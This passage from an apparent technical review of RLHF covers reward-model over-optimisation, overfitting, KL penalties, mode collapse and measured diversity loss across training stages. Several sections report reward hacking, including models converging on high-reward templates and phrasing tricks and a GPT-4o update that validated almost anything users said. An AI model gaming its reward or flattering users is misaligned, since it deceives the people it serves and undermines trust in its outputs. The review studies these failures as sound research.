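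The peak gain in gold score grew slowly, roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained almost as much, 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Growth was similarly slow when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

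A simple model explains why more data helps so slowly. Suppose the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m responses is then, on average, about σ√(2 log m) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. Selecting the best of n responses also uses a KL divergence of roughly log n. If every response in the data could answer every prompt, the gain at a KL divergence of K is at most

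σ√(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2M))

Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit that the data places on the gain by only 37%. The KL divergence at which that limit becomes the binding one rises from about 7 to 13. Developers with more comparisons can therefore let the policy drift further, but only slightly.

Aouad and colleagues' model leaves out a reward model's ability to generalise from one response to similar ones. They also didn't train any policies. Besides best-of-n, they tested RLHF's best policy by reweighting sampled responses and got similar results.

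### Whether this is overfitting

Researchers disagree about whether over-optimisation is a kind of overfitting. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, calls it a measurement problem rather than a generalisation problem, because the policy's reward-model score rises even on validation data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) attributes it to overfitted reward models and describes generalisation to new prompts, responses and policies as the central obstacle in reward modelling.

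Lambert's view has good support, because over-optimisation also happens with measures that aren't trained on data. ROUGE is a fixed formula that scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one. When Stiennon and colleagues used ROUGE to pick the best of up to 2,048 summaries, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with their reward models. Similarly, *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, with several reward designs, Qwen3 models that handle images and text converged on templates that earned a high reward whatever the input.

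This has also happened to a public chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model validate almost anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. According to Lambert, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which outweighed the main rewards. The new version had done well in offline tests, and users in trials had preferred it. More ratings of the same kind would probably not have helped, because people were rewarding agreement.

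Gao and colleagues' experiment is harder to describe as a measurement problem. The gold model both labelled the comparisons and scored the results, so every label was correct by definition. The proxies went wrong because they hadn't fully learned what the gold model rewards, and training them on more comparisons reduced the error.

Lambert's chapter *Over Optimization* lists three sources of error that Schulman described in a 2023 talk:

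- approximation error, when the reward model cannot represent people's preferences exactly
- estimation error, when it overfits its limited training data
- optimisation error, which arises in training the policy

Lambert says it is still unclear which of these cause the failures seen in chat models. Gao and colleagues' data experiment points to estimation error, because they changed only the number of comparisons and kept the proxy at 12 million parameters. Anthropic's researchers found more evidence of estimation error in 2022. They trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, and a policy's gains on one eventually stopped carrying over to the other. Larger proxies help, which suggests approximation error, but this could also be because larger models learn more from the same comparisons.

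Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Developers can avoid overfitting by stopping reward-model training at the lowest held-out loss, but the reward model will still have errors because its data is limited, and a policy can exploit those errors. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without overfitting, and Lambert is right to separate the two. But calling over-optimisation a measurement problem hides a practical difference between sources of error. Collecting more comparisons will reduce the errors that come from limited data, but not those that come from a preference for flattery shared by the labellers.

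### What an overfitted reward model adds

If overfitting only increases every reward margin by the same factor, best-of-n still picks the same responses, and in RLHF, multiplying the KL penalty by that factor cancels the effect.

Memorised exceptions are worse because they change which responses score highest. Gao and colleagues describe a simple case in which the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. If a response's proxy score is s above average, its gold score is on average above average by

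s × variance of gold / (variance of gold + variance of noise)

If the gold reward has a variance of 1 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, two-thirds of any gain in the proxy score is real. If overfitting doubles the variance of the noise, only half of the gain is real, and stopping policy training earlier can't recover the difference.

In this simple case the gold score never falls, however hard the policy optimises the proxy. For it to fall, the proxy must make rare but very large errors, or errors that grow as the policy moves away from the training data. Gao and colleagues think the growing errors caused most of the decline they saw. Overfitting can produce the rare, large errors, as in Zhu and colleagues' three-armed bandit, where a single chance win gave a bad response an unlimited score.

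According to Aouad and colleagues' theory, for further optimisation never to do harm, a reward model would have to score each response at its expected true reward, averaged over whatever the comparisons leave uncertain. The average score of any policy's responses would then equal their average true reward, so more optimisation might stop helping but would never hurt. In their model with error-free labels, a response that has won its only comparison should score just 0.56 standard deviations above average. The usual loss instead keeps pushing that score up, and an optimiser will select responses whose scores are too high.

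The experiments so far don't show how large this effect is in language models. Malik and colleagues got mixed results with extra epochs, and Zhu and colleagues used each reward model's best checkpoint, which removed much of the overfitting before policy training began. To measure the effect directly, researchers could save a reward model after each epoch on noisy labels, optimise a policy against each copy, and compare where the gold scores peak.

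## Why continued optimisation narrows a model's outputs

The example of the ten good summaries showed that a policy can lose most of its variety even when the reward model makes no mistakes. The same can happen when people disagree about which response is better. Suppose a reference model gives response A half the time and response B the other half, and 60% of people prefer A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A then scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, higher than B. A reward model with this gap predicts people's choices as well as any model can, so it has no error for the policy to exploit.

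The best policy under RLHF's objective multiplies the reference model's odds by exp(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The odds of A over B are therefore 1.5 to the power of 1/β:

| β | Odds of A over B | Share of A | Chance that ten requests all return A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 98.3% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

The optimal policy reproduces the split in people's preferences only when the KL penalty coefficient β is 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1. At those values, the policy that best satisfies the training objective almost never produces B, the less preferred response.

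Slocum and colleagues trace this to the two jobs that the KL penalty does at once:

−β × KL(policy, reference) = β × entropy(policy) + β × average of log reference(y)

Entropy is the average of −log policy(y), and it is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. The other term favours responses that are likely under the reference model. β therefore sets how much variety counts relative to reward, and at β = 0.1 variety has a tenth of the weight needed to preserve the 60:40 split.

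*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, arguing that the penalty prevents collapse because the best policy gives some probability to every response the reference model can produce. Those responses do keep some probability, but at β = 0.05 a user would need about 3,300 requests, on average, to see B once.

### How training time replaces β

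Stopping early limits the narrowing, and an idealised form of training shows by how much. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable number z(y), called a logit, for every response, with probabilities proportional to exp(z(y)). The reward is fixed, there is no KL penalty, and each update uses the exact average over all responses instead of a sample. The gradient of the average reward with respect to z(y) is then

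policy(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

Natural policy gradient, a method that measures an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities, removes the factor policy(y). The average reward is the same for every response, and adding one number to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, so it drops out too. A step of size η therefore adds ηr(y) to each logit, which multiplies each probability by exp(ηr(y)) before rescaling. After t steps from the reference model,

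policy(y) = reference(y) × exp(ηt × r(y)) / Z

This is the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, with ηt in place of 1/β. With η = 0.01, the policy in the 60:40 example writes A 60% of the time after 100 steps, 98.3% after 1,000 and 99.97% after 2,000. Nothing in the objective stops it from going further. Some developers train without a penalty. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, a family of open models, has no KL penalty.

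If there is a penalty, each update also shrinks the policy's log-ratios to the reference model by a factor of 1 − ηβ. After t steps, the policy matches the best one for a weaker pull towards the reward:

1/β (effective) = (1 − (1 − ηβ)^t) / β

With β = 0.1 and η = 0.1, A's share is 59.6% after 10 steps and 92.9% after 100, and it approaches 98.3% as training continues. So stopping early has the same effect as choosing a larger β.

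Early stopping can preserve variety without keeping bad responses, because training suppresses much worse responses before it separates those with similar rewards. If the example included a response C that scored three points below B, the odds of C against B would fall about 400-fold by ηt = 2, while A would still have only 69% of the probability that A and B share. But the best time to stop varies between prompts. If people preferred A by 80:20, its share would reach 98.3% at ηt = 2.9 instead of 10.

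Real training doesn't meet most of these assumptions, since PPO works from samples and a language model uses the same weights for every response. Multiplying a PPO learning rate by the number of updates therefore doesn't give 1/β, though the direction of the effect is more dependable than the formula.

### Equally good responses

The formula has a different consequence when two responses have the same reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, write the best policy's log odds as

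log(policy(A)/policy(B)) = log(reference(A)/reference(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

If the rewards are equal, the last term is zero for any β. Suppose a reference model solves a problem by algebra nine times as often as by geometry, and both solutions are correct. The optimal policy may stop giving wrong answers, but it still uses algebra nine times as often as geometry. The penalty can slow the loss of a common response, but it never restores a rare one like the geometric solution. Weakening the penalty doesn't make geometry more likely relative to algebra, and strengthening it only keeps the policy closer to the reference model, which seldom used geometry.

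A rare response can become more likely than a common one only if it has a higher reward. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the reference model gives one response a probability of 1.7% and another 0.26%, and their rewards are 0.75 and 1. The best policy makes the common response more likely when β is above 0.13 and the rare one more likely when β is below it. The two are equally likely only at that threshold, which would be different for another pair.

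GX-Chen and colleagues tested tied rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B, an open model, to output a random number that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was right, and anything else earned 0. Across several values of β and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured.

The outputs collapsed more than their formula predicts. The best policy should have kept the starting model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, the trained model should still have produced both numbers. Any run that settled on 2 moved against the ratio. The way training reaches its solution must therefore also matter.

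### The case against expected return

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that would cover ties. Expected return is the average reward over the policy's own responses, so it weights every response by how often the policy already writes it. Under the ordinary gradient, which keeps the factor policy(y), the log odds change at the rate

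policy(A) × (r(A) − average) − policy(B) × (r(B) − average)

Suppose responses A and B are correct, C is wrong, and the policy writes them 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B are each 0.2 above average, but A receives three times the push because it is three times as common. If training continues until C's share falls to 2%, the odds of A over B rise from 3:1 to about 8:1, and when C's share reaches 0.2%, they are about 22:1. Natural policy gradient would have kept the odds at 3:1.

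Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under expected return, whatever the algorithm and with or without a penalty. Their equation doesn't support so broad a claim, because it describes only the ordinary gradient. Natural policy gradient has the same objective but doesn't drive apart the probabilities of equally rewarded responses. Adding a KL penalty changes the objective, and the best policy under the new objective keeps equally rewarded responses at the ratio they had in the reference model. When the penalty coefficient β is small, though, the pull back towards that ratio is weak.

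One experiment used GRPO, a common method that compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts, to train policies to move through a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions. Even with an entropy bonus to encourage exploration, the policy put most of its probability on one region. Dividing each reward by how often that outcome occurred in the group led the policy to cover all four regions and reduced its distance from a distribution proportional to reward from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The two-dimensional result is good evidence that weighting outcomes by their frequency contributes to collapse.

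Sampling can also break ties. If a batch happens to contain more 1s than 2s, the update may favour 1, and the next batch will probably contain more 1s. A number that stops appearing in the samples receives no further reward. This process could explain a run that settled on 2, although neither team tested that explanation.

### Whether the direction of the KL penalty matters

The usual penalty uses the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the policy's responses. The forward KL divergence averages log(reference/policy) over the reference model's responses, so it becomes large when the policy almost never generates responses that the reference model often generates.

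Lambert explains the standard view that minimising the forward divergence from a target spreads a model over all of the target's peaks, while minimising the reverse divergence can concentrate it on one. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) therefore attributes the loss of diversity to the reverse divergence and describes the forward divergence as the ideal solution. *ARMOR* (2026) takes a similar view of reasoning models. With reverse penalties of β ≤ 0.1, continued training discarded useful lines of reasoning, and the forward divergence rose much higher.

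GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the standard view applies when a model is too simple to match its target, as when someone fits a single bell curve to data with two peaks. A sufficiently flexible model can match the target exactly, which makes both divergences zero, so the target's shape determines the model's outputs. In the 60:40 example with β = 0.1, the target gives A 98.3% of the probability, so a policy that matches it writes A 98.3% of the time whichever divergence the developers minimise.

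Using the forward divergence as the penalty is a separate change, because it gives the objective a new best policy:

policy(y) = β × reference(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Here Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Equal rewards again leave the reference ratio unchanged. For the 60:40 preference, the two penalties compare as follows:

| β | Share of A, reverse penalty | Share of A, forward penalty |
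|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 59.8% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 89.2% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 94.2% |
| 0.01 | Almost exactly 100% | 98.8% |

Once β is small, halving it roughly halves B's share under the forward penalty, whereas under the reverse penalty B's share shrinks exponentially. GX-Chen and colleagues' point is that both penalties still end with one dominant response. Large rewards have the same effect as a small β, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) similarly finds that the forward penalty fails when rewards are large. It also finds that a penalty based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative, is extremely vulnerable.

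GX-Chen and colleagues' argument depends on the policy being flexible enough to match its target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines what happens when it isn't. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, then as β shrinks, the target approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among the correct ones unchanged. That target may be very diverse, but to match it, the network would have to adjust its probabilities at every token according to how often each continuation leads to a correct answer.

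If the network can't do that, the most accurate policies it can represent tend to repeat a few safe answers, and a smaller β pushes it towards them. This prediction is qualitative, and it probably doesn't explain the runs with 1s and 2s, since a network can easily represent a choice between two digits. It is more plausible for long proofs or programs, and if it holds there, the standard view of the reverse divergence is partly right.

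### Majorities and minorities

The 60:40 calculation applies to any disagreement between people. Slocum and colleagues prove that if a share p of people prefer a response to its alternative, the best policy's probability for that response is proportional to the reference model's probability times p^(1/β). If β = 0.1 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the best policy gives the response that 80% of people prefer 99.9999% of the time.

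Slocum and colleagues give the example of a survey on reducing income inequality in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage and the rest divide among three other policies. A model that recommends a higher minimum wage 99% of the time misrepresents the public. The same sharpening can make a model use one of two synonyms almost exclusively when people only slightly prefer it. It can also hurt problem-solving. If 60% of the preferred solutions to geometry problems avoid coordinates, the model may keep avoiding coordinates on a problem that needs them.

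Some sharpening is useful, however. A 60:40 split may mean that 60% of people consistently prefer A and 40% consistently prefer B, or that everyone slightly prefers A but often clicks the wrong button. In the second case, always writing A would be right, but a single comparison from each person can't distinguish the two cases. Slocum and colleagues used the HH-RLHF dataset. They note that labellers disagreed on 37% of its comparisons and that researchers attribute much of this disagreement to random error.

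Researchers tested the theory by training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model on HH-RLHF with DPO, then generating 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The DPO model often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. When they trained with twice as much weight on entropy as on closeness to the reference model, the stories varied more and the quality of the writing fell only slightly. This supports the theory, because changing the weight on entropy changed the variety. It doesn't show that DPO caused all the repetition, because the model had already been through instruction tuning.

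### Biases from the starting model

Besides a low β, an imbalance inherited from the starting model can make a policy misrepresent people's preferences. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this can happen even at β = 1 with a perfect reward model. If the starting model writes A 1% of the time and B 99%, and 60% of people prefer A, the optimal policy writes A only 1.5% of the time. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the policy completely disregards a group's preferences. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same mathematical family doesn't remove the bias.

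Early stopping can't remove the bias either. In the idealised training, stopping at ηt = 1 gives the correct 60:40 split if the reference model starts even. If it starts at 1:99, the policy reaches 60:40 only at about ηt = 12. By then, on any other prompt with a 60:40 preference and an even start, the policy writes the favourite 99% of the time. Xiao and colleagues conclude more generally that early stopping reduces the bias, but the target itself remains biased.

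The experiments used Llama 2 7B and OPT-1.3B, an older open model. For pairs of generated responses to the same prompt, they compared how strongly the reference model and the reward model favoured one response over the other. The reference model's preferences were mostly close to 0 or 100%, while the reward model's were much more moderate. Training with a method designed to match the reward model's preferences cut the average mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

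These measurements are weaker evidence about opinions than they seem. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain many of the extreme values, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Even if two responses are both 50 tokens long, the odds between them are almost 200:1 when each token in one is 10% less probable than its counterpart in the other, though both might express the same opinion. The new method also generally lowered the entropy of the text, so matching preferences between pairs of responses didn't make the output more varied.

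Labellers can reinforce the starting model's tendencies. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), as described by Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, found that labellers tend to favour text to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the responses are equally correct. Researchers call this preference for familiar text typicality bias. Matching the responses on correctness matters because labellers might otherwise favour high-probability text only because it is correct more often.

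Typicality bias breaks the tie between equally good responses. Suppose it adds α × log reference(y) to each response's true reward. The best policy is then

policy(y) = reference(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true reward(y)/β) / Z

With α and β both 0.1, the exponent is 2. If the reference model produces algebraic and geometric solutions in a ratio of nine to one, the policy produces them in a ratio of 81 to one, even though both are equally good. Unlike in the 60:40 example, the reward here departs from quality. As with labellers' liking for flattery, more comparisons from similar people would not correct this.

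### Exchanging entropy for performance

Narrowing and improvement often happen together. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted a simple curve to performance R and policy entropy H during training:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

Here a and b are positive constants fitted to each model and task. The quantity exp(H) can be read as the effective number of equally likely choices for the next token, so performance rises linearly as that number falls. When H reaches zero, the policy has one choice left and the predicted performance is b − a, the highest the curve allows.

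In the idealised training, the average reward rises with ηt at a rate equal to the variance of the reward among the policy's responses. Once all the responses earn the same reward, favouring some over others can't raise the average any further, which may be why gains run out. In principle, many different correct answers could still remain at that point. The fitted curve describes what happened in the training runs, but doesn't prove that a model must lose all its variety to reach its best performance.

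The curve also comes from mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. It may not hold when a reward model scores stories or advice, because optimisation can keep reducing entropy after the responses' real quality has started to fall.

### Why more comparisons would not cure it

More comparisons reduce overfitting, but they don't remove narrowing that comes from the objective. With 100 labels on the 60:40 pair, the estimated difference in score has a standard error of about 0.2. At β = 0.1, the best policy would write A 88% of the time if the estimate were one standard error too low, and 99.8% of the time if it were one standard error too high. With 10,000 labels, the range shrinks to between 97.9% and 98.6%, so the policy still almost always writes A.

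Overfitting can narrow the outputs further by pushing the margin above 0.41. Stopping the reward model's training early enough prevents this, but optimising against an accurate reward model still leads to 98.3%.

More data restores variety when the training target is varied. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, in three of the four models, two answers from the same model matched more often than two people's answers, typically 1.6 to 2.9 times as often. After training on enough examples, all four models' answers matched about as often as people's. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the distribution of human answers, so better learning brings the model's variety closer to people's. RLHF with a small β trains it towards a much narrower distribution. Two people choosing between A and B would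 pick the same response 52% of the time, while two responses from the best policy at β = 0.1 would match 97% of the time, no matter how many comparisons the developers collected.

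## How much diversity is lost and at which stage

The formula for the best policy predicts that preference training narrows a model's outputs, but not how much variety real models lose. Researchers measure this by drawing many responses from a model before and after each stage of training. The loss they find depends on what they count as a different response.

### Measuring variety

Suppose a model writes three summaries of the beach post:

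- First date tomorrow, what should I bring?
- Meeting a girl at the beach; packing tips?
- Is half an hour too far to cycle?

The simplest measures count distinct n-grams, which are sequences of n words. All 23 words here are different, so these summaries get the highest possible score. If the model had written the first-date summary three times, only 7 of the 21 words would be distinct, and only 6 of the 18 two-word sequences. Longer texts inevitably reuse words, so many researchers use expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which divides the number of distinct n-grams by the number that random text of the same length would contain.

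Word counts don't show that two of these summaries contain the same question, what to bring. To compare meanings, researchers use a sentence-embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two texts is 1 minus the cosine similarity of their lists. It is 0 for texts with the same meaning and about 1 for unrelated texts. If the two packing summaries have the same meaning and the cycling summary is unrelated to both, the three distances are 0, 1 and 1, and the semantic diversity is their average, 0.67.

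The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. It puts the cosine similarities of all the pairs in a square table, divides the table by the number of responses, and finds its eigenvalues λ:

Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ log λ)

In this example the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, because two of the three summaries share one meaning and the other has a different one. The score is 1.9, on a scale from 1 for three identical summaries to 3 for three unrelated ones.

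Researchers can apply any of these measures within one prompt or across prompts. Within a prompt, they compare many responses to the same post and average the result over posts. Across prompts, they take one response per post and compare those responses with each other. A model that always writes the same summary for a given post has no variety within a prompt but plenty across prompts. If it also ends every summary with "What should I do?", it loses some variety across prompts too.

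Recording the entropy of the next-token probabilities during training takes less compute than measuring the variety of finished outputs, but entropy is only a rough substitute. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the variety of next-token predictions and the variety of finished outputs differently.

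### Supervised fine-tuning compared with RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, made the first controlled comparison of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. They trained LLaMA 7B and five sizes of OPT to summarise Reddit posts, using one epoch of supervised fine-tuning followed by PPO with a KL penalty of 0.05. They then sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Each RLHF policy started from the supervised model it was compared with, so any difference comes from the reinforcement learning stage.

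The table gives the results for OPT, averaged over three ways of splitting the data. Each cell shows the value after supervised fine-tuning, then the value after RLHF.

| Model size | Distinct n-grams within a prompt | Semantic distance within a prompt | Semantic distance across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.81, 0.15 | 0.50, 0.15 | 0.73, 0.63 |
| 350M | 0.80, 0.15 | 0.46, 0.12 | 0.73, 0.71 |
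| 1.3B | 0.81, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.15 | 0.73, 0.68 |
| 2.7B | 0.80, 0.16 | 0.45, 0.13 | 0.74, 0.70 |
| 6.7B | 0.79, 0.07 | 0.45, 0.06 | 0.73, 0.73 |

RLHF removed between 69% and 87% of the semantic distance between responses to the same prompt, and the largest model lost the most. The loss across different prompts was much smaller, and the largest model lost nothing there. LLaMA also showed a large drop within prompts and a small one across them.

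Kirk and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, using LLaMA's reward model to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model. Variety across prompts was at least as high as the supervised model's, so they conclude that the reward model alone can't explain the drop under RLHF. However, best-of-16 also stays much closer to the supervised model than RLHF does, with a KL divergence of only 1.8.

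Early tests on a second task, general instruction following, found no meaningful difference in diversity between the supervised and RLHF models. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures work poorly on long responses, especially as RLHF models tend to write longer ones. Their evidence for a large loss of diversity therefore comes from short summaries.

They also varied the KL penalty from 0.01 to 1.0. Surprisingly, stronger penalties reduced variety within a prompt and generally made the summaries worse.

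Two other studies found the expected effect. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the penalty from 0.05 to 0.075 increased diversity and lowered the reward. *SuperHF* (2023) replaced PPO with repeated supervised training. Without a penalty, its trained model wrote very similar completions, but with a penalty of 0.35 they stayed almost as varied as the starting model's. A policy that stays close to the supervised model must have nearly the same variety, so Kirk and colleagues' runs with strong penalties probably failed to reach the best policy for their objective, which suggests a problem with PPO in practice more than with the formula.

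### Three training routes from one base model

Researchers have blamed different stages for the loss of diversity: DPO in storytelling, the reward step in creative tasks, and supervised fine-tuning in reasoning. Karouzos and colleagues looked for the reason in the training data. They compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after every stage of three training routes:

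- Think, which learns to reason at length before answering, through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning
- Instruct, which goes through the same three stages but answers directly
- RL-Zero, six models that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning

The team drew 16 responses per prompt, usually for 500 prompts on each of 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, maths problems, stories and contested questions. For Think, they compared only the final answers, without the reasoning. The table shows how much each stage changed semantic diversity, in percentage points, with the base model's level set at 100%.

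| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

The average semantic distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The effective number of different responses, out of 16, fell from about 3.4 to 1.8. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it fell to 1.3.

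The −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model, but Instruct's supervised fine-tuning started from the Think model, which had already lost 62 points. This stage therefore raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. That is probably because Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources than Think's, which were 2.3 million worked solutions written by just two other models.

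This fits Skobelev and colleagues' finding that supervised fine-tuning moves a model towards the variety of its training data. They saw the same thing with computer programs, where fine-tuning moved models towards the human level of variety whether they started above or below it. But the Olmo comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct and Think were also fine-tuned from different models.

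DPO lowered diversity by 23 points in Instruct but only 4 in Think, probably because Think had little diversity left to lose. On GSM8K, DPO slightly raised Instruct's diversity. A stage's measured effect therefore depends heavily on what came before it, and neither figure is a general estimate of how much diversity DPO removes.

The reinforcement learning results are weaker evidence about RLHF because Olmo's developers used rewards that a program can check, such as whether code passes its tests, instead of a reward model trained on comparisons. Even so, Instruct's loss on GSM8K equals 37% of the base model's diversity, though its average is only −5.

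RL-Zero's six models may have kept their variety, at 93%, because training had changed them so little. They solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems, close to the base model's 56% and far below Think's 93%. A judge also preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. RL-Zero's result is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning does little harm by itself.

Unlike Kirk and colleagues, Karouzos and colleagues found that the variety of wording mostly held steady or rose. On story prompts, Think's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the semantic distance between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories became more similar even as their wording became more varied, so a developer who only counted n-grams would have concluded that training had made the model more diverse.

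Switching off Think's reasoning cut accuracy by up to 32 points but didn't bring the variety back, apart from small gains on stories and formatting instructions. The narrowing is therefore in the model's weights and doesn't come from reasoning before each answer. The overall loss of diversity may be larger than measured, because the team sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, while the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. Lower temperatures favour likely tokens, so the base model would probably be more varied in normal use.

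### Similarity between different models

None of the measurements above test whether models differ from each other. If they don't, a user who keeps getting the same story from one model won't be helped by trying another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied how similar language models' answers to open-ended requests are and, according to Karouzos and colleagues, found highly homogeneous outputs across a wide range of model families and sizes.

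Olmo's training data suggests that models from different developers could become alike by learning from the same few teacher models. Think learned from solutions written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and Instruct learned partly from GPT-4's responses. Models that share teachers should come to resemble them, and therefore each other. Typicality bias, labellers' preference for familiar text, would also make models more alike if different developers' labellers like the same phrases. The Olmo comparison doesn't directly test either explanation because it covers only one family of models.

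### Variety during a single run

To tell whether the second epoch reduces diversity more than the first, or whether stopping halfway would have preserved most of it, researchers need to measure diversity repeatedly during one run, not only at the end of each stage. Few studies have done this, and most of those trained models on maths problems with checkable answers.

The study closest to ordinary RLHF is a large PPO experiment at ByteDance, reported in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It used six million prompts and scored responses with a mixture of automatic checks and a reward model that compares each response with a reference answer. Test scores peaked at around 3,500 steps and then gradually declined, as the model learned phrasing patterns that raised its reward without improving its answers. The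 entropy of its responses fell throughout training, even while test scores were still rising, so a developer who stopped at the best test score would already have lost some of the original variety.

Entropy seems a reasonable guide to variety within a run of this kind. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.89 between entropy and n-gram diversity during reinforcement learning. Both fell further when the model took more update steps on each batch, as with extra inner epochs of PPO. But the Olmo stories show that n-gram diversity can rise while meanings converge, so this correlation doesn't guarantee that entropy tracks the variety of ideas.

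Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, give the clearest figures by epoch. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model for 20 epochs, drawing eight solutions to each problem and rewarding the correct ones. As an indirect measure of variety they used Pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

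Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 1% of attempts, always with the same unusual method. Its Pass@256 is 92%. If training makes that method ten times rarer, Pass@256 falls to 23%, while the single-attempt success rate falls by less than one percentage point.

Between the fifth and twentieth epochs, the single-attempt success rate on two sets of difficult problems rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. Over the same period, Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

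Chen and colleagues argue that most updates were spent on problems the model could already solve. The share of weight on problems with at least seven correct solutions out of eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3% during training. More practice on these problems can't expand what the model can solve, but it further concentrates probability on the solutions the model already favours. To test this, they trained only on problems where all eight solutions were wrong. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks, which is good evidence that repeated practice on solved problems causes the decline.

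The narrowing can also spread to problems the model hasn't solved. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different answers a model gave over successive epochs and compared this with the count from an equal number of base model samples. The trained model gave fewer different answers on average, and the loss was greater on unsolved questions, where trying new answers would help most.

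Supervised fine-tuning narrows outputs during a run as well. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared an early, a middle and a late checkpoint of a model fine-tuned on maths:

| Checkpoint | Training loss | Entropy | Success on one attempt | Further gain from several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.178 | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 points |
| Middle | 0.111 | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 points |
| Late | 0.002 | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 points |

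Entropy fell throughout, but the gain from several attempts rose before it fell. Some early narrowing therefore did no harm, but by the last checkpoint the model had lost more from reduced variety than it had gained in single-attempt accuracy. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on GSM8K. Single-attempt accuracy improved while the chance of success over many attempts fell.

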